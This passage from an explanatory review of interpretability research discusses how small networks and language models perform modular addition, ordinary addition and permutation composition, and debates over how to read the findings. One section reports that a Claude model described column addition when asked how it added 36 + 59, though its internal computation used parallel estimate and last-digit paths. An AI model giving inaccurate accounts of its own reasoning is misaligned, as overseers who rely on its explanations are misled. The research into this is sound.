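In another description of the same arithmetic, the network carries three signals, two of which cancel. Copying the sum raises the output by 4, copying the difference lowers it by 4, and copying the third unit raises it by 4, for a net increase of 4. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, compare this to computing x − x + x, which copies the input in two different ways. Makelov and colleagues accept that the labels are artificial in this small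 example, because rotating the hidden layer makes the suspect direction and the third unit swap roles.

Their main evidence comes from GPT-2 Small and the name-completion task, in which John gives Mary a drink. They studied a multilayer perceptron that earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and searched it for a direction that represents whether the recipient's name comes first or second. Copying activations along the direction they found reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured as the gap between the two names' scores, by 46.7% on average. Copying the perceptron's entire hidden activation increased the gap by 8%. When they removed the part of the learned direction that the perceptron's output weights ignore, the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. By contrast, a direction in the residual stream, which carries information between layers, reduced the gap by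 140.7%, enough to reverse the average preference, and by 127.5% after the same kind of removal.

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and regard such effects as facts about how networks represent information. They also think the GPT-2 evidence is weak. Copying along the perceptron direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, although the model gets over 90% of the sentences right. They conclude that the search found nothing there. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often contribute to one answer, so a component that consistently closes half the gap matters even if it seldom changes the answer alone.

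Wu and colleagues also argue that the removal test would reject the third unit in the small network, which is the direction Makelov and colleagues consider sound. After removing the part that the output weights map to zero, copying along what remains gives 1.8 instead of 5. But this figure depends on using the remaining part at its reduced length. The definition of copying along a direction requires a length of one, and rescaling the remaining part to that length gives 5 again. What remains of the suspect direction also gives 5 when rescaled, so the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network. It may still be informative in GPT-2, where the perceptron's output has 768 dimensions instead of one.

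In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain how copying part of a layer's state can have a larger effect than copying all of it. They prove that when a state is divided into perpendicular parts, the effects of copying each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of copying the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. If the approximation holds for GPT-2's perceptron, copying the rest of its activation must contribute about −55%, which added to the part's 46.7% gives the whole's −8%.

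Tanyel and Ayvaz then show that the choice of training objective accounts for most of the excess. Distributed alignment search usually rewards larger effects without limit, so it selects directions whose effects the rest of the state would normally offset. In one small model given film reviews, copying a learned direction just before the output changed the answer three times as much as replacing the whole review. When they changed only the objective, to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. A large effect from a learned direction is therefore not, by itself, strong evidence that the network relies on that direction. This also applies to the directions found by Makelov and colleagues, who trained them to make the change as large as possible.

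Méloux and colleagues consider the dispute resolved once each side states its goal, because Wu and colleagues want explanations that support prediction and control. Stating the goals settles part of the dispute. An engineer who wants to alter GPT-2's answer can use the perceptron direction even if it is dormant in ordinary runs. Someone who wants to know whether the perceptron normally passes on the position of the name should pay more attention to the 8% figure for the whole activation.

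They could still disagree about whether the perceptron carries two signals that cancel or no signal. In the small copying network, no experiment could settle this, because both descriptions predict the same output for every intervention. Makelov and colleagues admit that they have no definition of a true mechanistic explanation, but they give reasons to prefer "no signal" for GPT-2. They think it unlikely that strong signals would often cancel almost exactly, and they expect similar directions in any perceptron that lies between two components that communicate. Their best argument is that they also found such directions after replacing the perceptron's weights with random numbers, which can't contain a signal stored by training.

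## Why have researchers reported different procedures for addition?

Several research groups have trained small networks to add and reported different procedures. Most of this work uses modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 6 = 2. The task has so few possible inputs that researchers can test every one, and a small network can get them all right. It should therefore be one of the easiest tasks in which to identify a network's procedure.

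### The clock procedure

One way to add hours is to add angles. Each number n is at the angle kn around a circle, where k is the angle between one number and the next. On a 12-hour clock k is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. These angles add up to 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°. The number at 60° is 2, so 8 plus 6 is 2 on the clock.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reported that small transformers add in this way. Their name for the procedure was Fourier multiplication, but most later papers call it the clock. A network can't add angles directly, so it works with coordinates:

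1. Represent a as (cos ka, sin ka) and b as (cos kb, sin kb).
2. Multiply these coordinates to find the position of a + b:
cos(k(a + b)) = cos ka cos kb − sin ka sin kb
sin(k(a + b)) = sin ka cos kb + cos ka sin kb
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(k(a + b − c)), and output the answer with the highest score.

For 8 + 6, the coordinates are (−0.5, −0.87) and (−1, 0). Step 2 gives (0.5, 0.87), which is the position of 2. The answer 2 scores 1, but its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, so a small error could change the output. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the networks avoid this problem by using several circles at once, each with a different k. On a circle with k = 150°, for example, 1 and 3 are almost opposite 2 and score −0.87. Adding the two circles' scores gives 2 for the right answer, 0 for its neighbours and 1 for the highest-scoring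 wrong answers.

Nanda and colleagues' main network had one layer and added numbers modulo 113, giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. After training on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, it answered nearly all the others correctly. It used five circles, and the clock's formula, with one fitted weight per circle, accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five circles from the scores sharply increased the network's loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Removing everything except the five circles cut the loss by 70%.

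They also found that, for 433 of the 512 units in the network's perceptron, a formula built from sines and cosines on one circle, and products of two of these, captured over 85% of the variation in the unit's activation. Replacing those activations with the formula's values raised the loss by only 3%. This is strong evidence that the network relies on circles and that the coordinates of a + b are present in the perceptron's activations. It doesn't explain how the units compute the products, because each unit can only take a weighted sum and turn negative totals into zero, and neither operation multiplies inputs together.

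### The pizza procedure

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found another procedure that uses the same circles. They trained two kinds of transformer to add modulo 59. One was an ordinary transformer, in which the input determines how much attention each position gets. In the other, they fixed the attention to weight both numbers equally, so the network adds the two sets of coordinates at the start.

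The midpoint of two positions is their sum divided by two. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 8 and 6 lies inside the circle in the direction of 7, while the midpoint of 1 and 1 is at 1. Both pairs add up to 2, but their midpoints lie in opposite directions from the center. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 2 lie on the line through 1 and 7. Zhong and colleagues compare the regions around such lines to pairs of pizza slices, and the network has to compute which pair of slices contains the midpoint.

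The steps are:

1. Represent a and b as positions on a circle, as the clock does.
2. Find their midpoint, which lies on the line through the centre of the circle at the angle k(a + b)/2.
3. Double the midpoint's angle. The direction of 1 is 30° and the direction of 7 is 210°, and doubling either one gives the direction of 2.
4. Give each answer c the score |cos(k(a − b)/2)| cos(k(a + b − c)).

The third step needs no multiplication, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t for any angle t, and a pair of units can compute an absolute value. For the midpoint of 8 and 6, where t is 210°, this approximation gives 0.37 instead of 0.5. Zhong and colleagues say that real networks use something more complicated.

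The pizza's score contains a factor, |cos(k(a − b)/2)|, that the clock's score lacks. This factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre of the circle. Four sums with the answer 2 show its effect when k is 30°:

| Sum | Difference between the numbers | Clock's score for 2 | Pizza's score for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 11 + 3 | 8 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 + 4 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

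In the last row, 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The same is true of 9 and 3, although 9 + 3 has a different answer. A single pizza therefore can't solve these sums, and a network that uses the procedure needs other circles to solve them. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still get very low scores.

### How Zhong and colleagues told them apart

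Zhong and colleagues defined two measures to distinguish the procedures. Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly each score responds to small changes in a's coordinates and in b's. The pizza uses only the total of the coordinates, so the two responses are the same. The clock multiplies a's coordinates by b's, so the effect of changing one number's coordinates depends on the other's. Distance irrelevance measures how much the score for the right answer varies among sums with the same difference a − b, relative to its overall variation. A low value means that the difference largely determines the score, as it does in the pizza.

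| Measure | Network with constant attention | Network with ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

The top row is weaker evidence for the pizza procedure than it appears. A network that adds the coordinates at the start will respond almost identically to changes in either number, whatever it does afterwards, so the 99.37% follows largely from the network's design. The figure does rule out the clock procedure for that network, but other procedures that start with the same addition remain possible.

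Zhong and colleagues obtained more convincing evidence by editing each network's inputs to leave only one circle. The pizza formula then accounted for about 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. That network's accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between a and b, as the pizza formula predicts, while the ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

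They next trained many networks with attention partway between constant and ordinary. Networks with attention closer to constant mostly used the pizza, and those with attention closer to ordinary mostly used the clock. In wider networks, the switch to the clock came when attention was closer to ordinary, which they explain by saying that width strengthens the linear layers relative to attention. The change was gradual enough that they suspect some networks use the clock on some circles and the pizza on others. If so, the question of which procedure such a network uses has no single answer for the whole network, though it may have one for each circle.

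Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer transformers met their strict test for arranging the numbers in a circle, and the share was between 6% and 12% for transformers with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless calls the circular arrangement a robust regularity across studies of modular addition.

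### Doubling an angle by numerical integration

Zhong and colleagues checked that the perceptron in a pizza network doubles the angle by running it on every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, worked out how it does so. They sorted the perceptron's units by circle and found that each unit has a phase, φ, that shifts its response around the circle. Its outgoing weights have a phase very close to 2φ. Apart from the factor for the midpoint's distance, the units on one circle together give answer c the score

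the sum over units i of wᵢ × ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φᵢ)] × cos(kc + 2φᵢ),

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and wᵢ depends on the size of the unit's weights. This has the form of a standard method for estimating the area under a curve by adding up rectangles. Each unit contributes one rectangle. With more and more units and evenly spread phases, the sum approaches an exact integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

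with φ going once around the circle. The right-hand side contains the full angle k(a + b), although each unit received only half of it.

In Yip and colleagues' main network, the rectangles came within 3% to 5% of the exact integral on average. They also wanted a guarantee that did not rely on running the network on every input, but the best limits on the error they could prove that way were between 48% and 70%. They attribute the gap to their incomplete understanding of how the rectangles' errors cancel. In 100 of 151 networks that differed only in their random starting point and training examples, every unit used the same circle for its input and its output.

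This account fills in a step that the pizza procedure left open. But it also revealed a problem, because the network finds midpoints and doubles angles, yet its outputs fit the clock formula better. The clock formula accounted for 98% of the variation in the network's full scores, and the pizza formula for 86%.

The explanation is that most units also respond weakly to a second circle with twice the step angle. This adds a term proportional to

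−cos(k(a − b)) cos(k(a + b − c)),

which is largest when a and b are opposite and the pizza's own score is zero. Suppose the term has a weight of 0.4. The scores for the four sums that equal 2 change from 1, 0.87, 0.50 and 0 to 0.60, 0.67, 0.70 and 0.40. They are now much more even, as the clock's are. Zhong and colleagues had seen circles of this kind in their own network and called them accompanying pizzas, but found that they contributed little to its answers.

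Zhong and colleagues define the pizza algorithm by the distance factor in the scores, not by the circuit that produces it. Yip and colleagues' network is closer to a clock by that standard, but judged by its intermediate steps, it is a pizza with a correction. Both groups could accept every measurement and still disagree about which standard the name refers to.

### The Chinese remainder procedure

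McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are two ways to carry out the same, more general procedure. This procedure resembles a method based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits a problem into smaller ones when the modulus is a product of numbers with no common factor. Since 12 = 3 × 4, for example, 8 + 6 modulo 12 can be split into one addition modulo 3 and another modulo 4. Dividing 8 and 6 by 3 leaves remainders of 2 and 0, which add up to 2. Dividing them by 4 leaves 0 and 2, which also add up to 2. The answer is 2, the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 in both cases.

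A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split up like this, so McCracken and colleagues replace exact remainders with neighbourhoods on a circle, which they call approximate cosets. On a circle with k = 30°, the neighbourhood of 2 is 1, 2 and 3. With k = 150° it is 7, 2 and 9, because 7 and 9 are next to 2 on that circle. Only 2 is in both neighbourhoods. In the general procedure, each unit responds when the answer is in a certain neighbourhood on one circle, and the network outputs the answer with the most support across circles.

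Few circles are enough. For circles chosen at random, McCracken and colleagues prove that, with probability at least ρ, the right answer beats every other by more than a fraction δ of its own score if the number of circles m satisfies

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

where n is the modulus. With n = 59, five circles give at least a 90% chance of a lead greater than a tenth. The required number grows only with the logarithm of n, and so did the number of circles they counted in trained networks.

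They tested the account on perceptron networks and transformers with one to four layers. In the first layer, a unit's total input before ReLU was usually one wave in a plus one wave in b, both on the same circle. Over a wide range of training settings, they could replace units in all the layers with fitted waves and keep full accuracy, although the later layers of transformers also needed waves in a + b. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to use circles that correspond to exact remainders.

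This is good evidence for a shared pattern. It is weaker evidence that all the networks use the same procedure in a stricter sense, because McCracken and colleagues deliberately leave open how a unit comes to respond to its neighbourhood, and they say that clocks and pizzas may do this very differently. Their account can still be false of a network. For example, a one-layer perceptron network without trainable coordinates for its inputs learns roughly n/2 circles, far more than the procedure needs.

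### Are there any clocks?

A later paper by some of the same researchers goes further. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, deny that ordinary training produces clocks at all. They start from the simple form for the total that a unit receives,

cos(ka + φ) + cos(kb + φ′),

and consider how the two phases are related. If φ and φ′ are always equal, the total depends only on the midpoint of a and b, and all the units on one circle together trace out a disc, as in the pizza. If the phases are unrelated, the units keep track of both positions separately and trace out a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. A clock should give a circle instead, because it has already reduced a and b to their sum. That can't happen when the units have this form.

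Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded two networks published by Zhong and colleagues, one labelled a pizza and the other a clock. In both, the units on the circle they examined traced out a disc, and two directions captured over 99% of the variation. They then trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair of inputs each unit responded to most strongly. On a scale where 0 means no difference, the results for constant and ordinary attention differed by 0.03, and both differed by at least 0.17 from the results for networks that received the two numbers' coordinates side by side.

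These results are strong evidence against the claim that ordinary attention produces the coordinates of a + b before the perceptron, which is how Zhong and colleagues describe the clock. They don't show that the two kinds of network are the same. In Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' own data, gradient symmetricity still separated constant from ordinary attention, with a difference of 0.78 on the same kind of scale, although some individual networks overlapped. The comparison based on each unit's strongest response also assumes the simple form, so it could easily miss a small contribution from multiplication. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report such a contribution in an appendix, where they find that some units in the ordinary networks also contain a wave in a + b and conclude that attention acts as a weak non-linear step there.

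Nanda and colleagues originally made a weaker claim than the one being disputed. They said that attention and the perceptron together compute the coordinates of a + b, and they found those coordinates in the perceptron's activations after ReLU. A disc before ReLU is compatible with this, since a pizza network also has the coordinates of a + b after ReLU, multiplied by the distance factor. The difference between measuring before and after ReLU may also explain why Nanda and colleagues needed products of waves to describe most units, while McCracken and colleagues usually needed only sums. ReLU turns a sum of waves into something that contains products, and Nanda and colleagues measured after it, while McCracken and colleagues measured before it.

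### Conflicts and levels of detail

Most of the accounts of modular addition are compatible because they describe the computation at different levels of detail. In the Chinese remainder account, a network combines evidence from several circles. The pizza account describes how it gets the evidence from one circle, and the numerical integration account describes how it doubles an angle. A single network can do all three, just as a program can find remainders by repeated subtraction and do each subtraction in a particular way. Whether clocks and pizzas count as the same procedure depends on the rule chosen for sameness.

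The accounts do conflict over what a network with ordinary attention has computed by the time information reaches the perceptron. Zhong and colleagues say it is the position of the sum, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues say it is mostly the midpoint. They can't both be right about the same activations, and the disc in the downloaded network favours the midpoint. A mixture is also possible, in which attention does a little of the multiplication and the perceptron does the rest.

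An analyst's mathematical tools can also make one procedure look like two. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes an example from modular multiplication. Earlier studies of networks trained on this task arranged the numbers in the order that suits addition. As a result, the networks seemed to use all the possible circles instead of a few, which suggested a different and less interpretable procedure from the one for addition.

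Replacing each number with an exponent turns multiplication modulo a prime into addition. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, starting from exponent 0. The exponents of 2 and 6 are 2 and 3, which add to 5, and the number with exponent 5 is 5. This matches direct multiplication, since 2 × 6 = 12 leaves a remainder of 5. With the numbers ordered by exponent, the network's representation again used only a few circles, and the procedure turned out to be adding exponents. The network had not changed, so the earlier contrast between the two tasks came from the choice of order.

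### Ordinary addition as a bag of heuristics

Language models learn ordinary addition, which doesn't wrap around, from text along with everything else. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. They gave the models short prompts such as "226 − 68 =", covering all four basic operations, and used only problems that the model got right.

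They first replaced the activations of one component at a time with those from a different problem. In Llama3-8B, they found a few attention heads that carry information about the numbers to the final position, and multilayer perceptrons in the middle and later layers that produce the answer there. They then set every other component to its average activation. The remaining circuit kept 96% of the full model's performance, measured by the score of the right answer.

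Within each of those later perceptrons, about 200 units, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to produce most of the effect. Many responded to a simple pattern. One was active for subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to an even first number, or to answers that leave a particular remainder when divided by some number. Nikankin and colleagues call each pattern a heuristic. They argue that the model does arithmetic through many weak heuristics, each adding a little to the right answer's score, rather than through a single algorithm.

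An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important units for each operation to at least one type of heuristic. Nikankin and colleagues tested whether these types matter by switching off all the units of one type at a time. Average accuracy fell by 29 percentage points from 95% on problems where the heuristic applied, and fell less on other problems. Switching off units from several relevant types at once reduced accuracy far more. The accuracy that remained after removing one type is consistent with overlapping heuristics, but it also means that no single type explains most of any answer.

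The model's errors were harder to explain. On average, more heuristic units applied to problems it got wrong than to problems it got right, but together those units contributed slightly less to the right answer, which Nikankin and colleagues consider the main cause of the errors. They acknowledge that they chose the types of heuristic themselves, from patterns that people can recognise.

More fundamentally, a unit that responds when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180 must already receive information about the difference between the two numbers. Calling the unit a heuristic describes when it is active and what it does next, but not how the model computed that information. An orderly procedure earlier in the model could have computed it.

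### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) propose such a procedure in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied GPT-J (80.5% correct), Pythia-6.9B (77.2%) and Llama3.1-8B (98.0%) on the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Nikankin and colleagues also studied two of these models, so the choice of models alone can't explain the different conclusions.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models represent a number by its position along a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, so they call the structure a generalised helix. Each number has nine values in this structure, one for the line and two for each circle.

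Different circles could supply different information about a sum such as 27 + 35. On the circle that repeats every 10, the two numbers are at 252° and 180°. These angles add up to 432°, which is a full turn plus 72°, the position of 2, so the last digit is 2. On the circle that repeats every 100, the numbers are at 97.2° and 126°, which add up to 223.2°, the position of 62. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on this circle, so on this circle alone a small error in the angle can change the answer. 62 and 162 have the same position on each of the four circles, so only the line distinguishes them.

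To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a sum with the wrong first number and then replaced that number's activations at one layer. The replacement was either the real activations for the right number or an approximation of them. They measured how much the score of the right answer rose, and the best layer for each replacement gave these results:

| Replacement | Rise in the right answer's score |
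|---|---|
| Real activations | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The nine directions with the most variation | 6.13 |
| Polynomial | 3.09 |

The helix recovered 86% of the full effect, more than any other approximation. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no such effect, so the shape isn't flexible enough to fit just any data. For dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, however, the nine most variable directions worked better than the helix, which suggests that the models also represent numbers in other ways.

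Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the calculation through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the final position. The perceptrons in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b, and those in layers 19 to 27 use it to raise the score of the answer. About 1% of the perceptron units were enough to solve 80% of the problems when all the others were held at their averages. Replacing the inputs of those units with a formula based on the helices gave roughly 75% of the performance achieved with the real inputs.

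Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that language models add by the clock procedure, but their evidence for the helices is much better than their evidence for the clock. Any model that adds correctly must hold information that distinguishes one sum from another, and a helix for a + b could come from multiplying coordinates, from doubling the angle of a midpoint or from a large set of separate rules. They suspect that the model multiplies coordinates, but they could not isolate that step, and they allow that the clock may be one of several methods working together. The helix for a + b also had less effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

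### Heuristics or a helix?

The two accounts overlap. A unit that is active when the answer ends in 2 counts as a heuristic in one study and as a unit that uses the circle that repeats every 10 in the other. A unit that is active for answers between 150 and 180 could be using the line or the largest circle. Both studies found that attention heads move the numbers to the final position and that later perceptrons produce the answer.

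The two accounts differ on what happens in between. If the clock account is right, every sum passes through one shared representation of a + b. Moving only its last-digit circles (those with periods 2, 5 and 10) from the position for 2 to the position for 5 should then change the answer from 62 to 65, whichever two numbers were in the prompt. If the model only has separate rules that respond to particular patterns in a and b, there is no reason to expect one change to work for every pair. Neither the 29-point loss of accuracy nor the 75% figure is a direct test of this.

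Both studies also depend on the models receiving a number such as 226 as a single unit of text. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that Gemma-2-9B receives one digit at a time, so it must use further steps to combine the digits. They add that models of other sizes may learn other procedures. GPT-J dates from 2021 and Llama3.1-8B from 2024, so results for them may not carry over to the much stronger models of 2026.

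### What a model reports about 36 + 59

Anthropic's 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* examined how one of the company's Claude models computed a single sum, 36 + 59. It described the model's activity in terms of features, which are interpretable building blocks of the model's computation, and traced how these features affected one another. It found two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the answer, and the other determined the last digit, using a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 and that makes answers ending in 5 more likely.

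Together, the two paths determine the answer. If the estimate is anywhere between 91 and 99, the nearest number ending in 5 is 95. Neither path has to compute the exact answer alone, and the model doesn't need to finish the units before starting on the tens.

This procedure resembles a small bag of heuristics, with one rule for a range and another for a last digit. It also resembles the helix, where the line and the largest circle give the size and the circle that repeats every 10 gives the last digit. A feature for "6 and 9" looks more like a table entry than a rotation, but a table of last digits needs only 100 entries, and a rotation on a circle of ten positions would give the same results. The three studies agree at a coarser level, since they all describe models that work out the last digit and the size partly separately.

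When asked how it got the answer, the model gave the method taught in schools, which is to add the units, carry the one and then add the tens. That explanation doesn't match the parallel paths. A model learns to explain addition from texts that people wrote, and nothing in training requires the explanation to describe the internal steps it learns for producing sums, which are whatever steps reduce its errors.

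The mismatch is good evidence that a model's account of its own procedure can be wrong, although we can't tell from one sum how often this happens. The model also gave this answer at once. If it writes out the units, the carry and the tens first, it can read those digits as it continues. Column addition might then accurately describe how it got from one line to the next, even if it still found 6 + 9 = 15 by looking up the last digit and estimating the size.

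## How was the dispute over group multiplication tested?

Researchers could reconcile most accounts of modular addition by treating them as descriptions at different levels of detail. The dispute over group multiplication, a related task, was sharper because two research groups trained the same kind of network and reported procedures that could not be equivalent. A third group then proposed its own account and tested it by how much they could use it to prove about the networks' accuracy.

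### Combining two rearrangements

The task is to find the single rearrangement of five objects that has the same effect as two given rearrangements done in order. Five objects have 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible questions.

The six ways to rearrange three books on a shelf form a group. This means that doing one rearrangement after another always gives one of the six, one of them changes nothing, and each can be undone by one of the six. The result can depend on the order in which they are done. If the books start in the order ABC, swapping the first two and then the last two gives BCA, while making the same swaps in the opposite order gives CAB.

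A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group. For example, the two rearrangements that leave the third book in place form a subgroup of the six rearrangements of three books. Following each of these two with the same further rearrangement gives a coset. If the further rearrangement swaps the books in the last two places, the coset contains the two rearrangements that move the third book to second place. The subgroup has three such cosets, which sort the six rearrangements by where the third book ends up. Applying the further rearrangement first instead gives cosets that sort them by which book ends up third.

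A representation assigns each rearrangement a matrix, a square grid of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. If the books sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each rearrangement is a rotation or reflection, and a two-by-two matrix can describe it. The sign representation uses a single number, 1 for an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number. Both representations are irreducible, meaning they don't split into smaller ones. For five objects, the counterpart of the triangle is the standard representation, which places them at five equally spaced points in four dimensions.

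### Matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks with one hidden layer combine rearrangements a and b in three steps:

1. Turn a and b into matrices, ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab), the matrix for the combined rearrangement.
3. Give each possible answer c the score trace(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)), where c⁻¹ undoes c and the trace is the sum of the numbers on the main diagonal.

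When c is right, c⁻¹ undoes ab, and the resulting matrix has the largest possible trace. For the triangle, that trace is 2. A wrong answer gives a trace of 0 if it differs from the right one by a reflection and −1 if by a rotation. The clock procedure for modular addition is a special case.

In the main network that Chughtai and colleagues studied, the sign and standard representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the scores. Of the 128 hidden units, 119 used only the standard representation, seven used only the sign, and two were never active. Removing the part of the hidden activations that matched ρ(ab) for the standard representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. This is strong evidence that the network depends on the standard representation. But the researchers did not work out how units that only add up their inputs and apply ReLU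 could multiply matrices.

### Cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied the same kind of network and noticed that the rearrangements' contributions to a unit took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup.

If the three books' places on the shelf are numbered 2, 0 and −2, from first to third, a unit could test whether book C ends up first. It would take the number of the place where the first rearrangement puts C and subtract the number of the place from which the second rearrangement moves a book to first place. If the result is zero, these are the same place and C ends up first; any other result rules that out. ReLU turns negative results into zero, so a second unit with the signs reversed has to detect them. When either unit is active, it counts against every answer that puts C first. With five objects there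 are 25 such tests, one for each object and final place, and together their results identify the answer.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks to multiply permutations of five objects. In 126 of them, removing every unit that failed a basic test for the coset pattern had no effect on accuracy.

Both teams found that units concentrate on particular representations and that the scores correlate with traces. Stander and colleagues explained the correlation differently, by proving that the number of cosets an answer shares with the right one can also correlate with the trace. The two accounts differ on the hidden layer. The matrix account doesn't explain why a unit's inputs take only a few values. The coset account predicts those values but doesn't explain why a unit should use only one irreducible representation, since a pattern that is constant on cosets can combine several. Chughtai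 and colleagues reported recovering the matrices ρ(ab) almost exactly from the activations, whereas Stander and colleagues found no evidence of matrix multiplication except in the sign representation, where it involves only 1 and −1.

Stander and colleagues also tested their account with interventions. Reversing the sign of one rearrangement's contribution reduced accuracy to 0%, but reversing both signs left it at 100%. This fits an account in which only a total of zero matters. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) reports nearly the same results, 0% and 99.69%, for networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, that group has no subgroups except the trivial one and the whole group, so those networks can't be using the coset procedure. The interventions could have counted against the coset account, but their results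 were weak evidence for it.

### ρ-sets

Wu and colleagues' own account starts from a ρ-set, a set of points that the matrices of a representation ρ only rearrange, such as the corners of the triangle. The numbers 2, 0 and −2 for the places on the shelf are, up to scale, the positions of the three corners along a line parallel to one side.

According to this account, a network has units for every pair of points in the ρ-set, gives each pair the same total weight, and uses the same line for all of them. For the standard representation, these conditions are enough to prove that the procedure works. Apart from a constant that is the same for every answer, and a change of scale, the score of answer c is

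score(c) = −(the sum over objects i of ReLU[h(pᵢ) − h(sᵢ)]),

where h gives the number of a place. The first rearrangement puts object i in place pᵢ. For c to be right, object i would have to be in place sᵢ at that point, so that the second rearrangement could take it to its place in c.

Suppose the first rearrangement swaps the last two books and the second swaps the first two. The right answer is CAB:

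| Book | Place after the first swap | Place required by CAB | Place required by ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 3 |

CAB scores 0 because every place matches. ABC has differences of 2, −4 and 2, so it scores −4. The differences always add up to zero, so if each place has a different number, any wrong answer has at least one positive difference and a negative score.

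This account explains both earlier observations, that each unit uses one representation and that its inputs are constant on cosets. The inputs are constant because every rearrangement that moves a given book to the same place contributes the same number. Wu and colleagues prove that a unit's response to one rearrangement fits a ρ-set exactly when it has both properties, so their main addition is an account of how the units work together. The ρ-set account may also explain why networks learned the standard representation more often than another four-dimensional one, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The smallest ρ-set has five points for the standard representation and ten for the other, so a full set of pairs needs 25 and 100 units respectively.

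He, Wang and colleagues (2026) later proved in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* that two patterns Wu and colleagues had observed also arise in a simpler network, whose units square their totals instead of applying ReLU. From almost any random starting point, training drives each unit towards a single irreducible representation and makes its response depend on only a pair of vectors. The theorem doesn't require the vectors to belong to a ρ-set, so it doesn't explain the cosets.

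### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues tested their account with a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The method uses a verifier, a program that takes a network's weights and an explanation and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The bound must hold even if the explanation is false. A record of the program's run is a mathematical proof of the bound, so a faster verifier gives a shorter proof.

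A good explanation should let a verifier prove a high lower bound on the network's accuracy with much less work than running the network on every input. Without an explanation, the verifier can always return 0%, which is true but useless, or run every input to get the exact accuracy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that even a record of a network's run on one input is a formal proof of its output, though not a good explanation.

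Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63:

| Type of proof | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use part of the explanation | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs give lower bounds because they assume the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. Among proofs that used the same simplification, the bound tended to be higher for networks that the simplification fitted better.

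For rearrangements, the verifier has four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an ideal network that follows the proposed procedure exactly.
2. Find a lower limit on the ideal network's lead, the gap between its score for the right answer and its highest score for a wrong one.
3. Find an upper limit on how much the real network's scores could reduce that lead.
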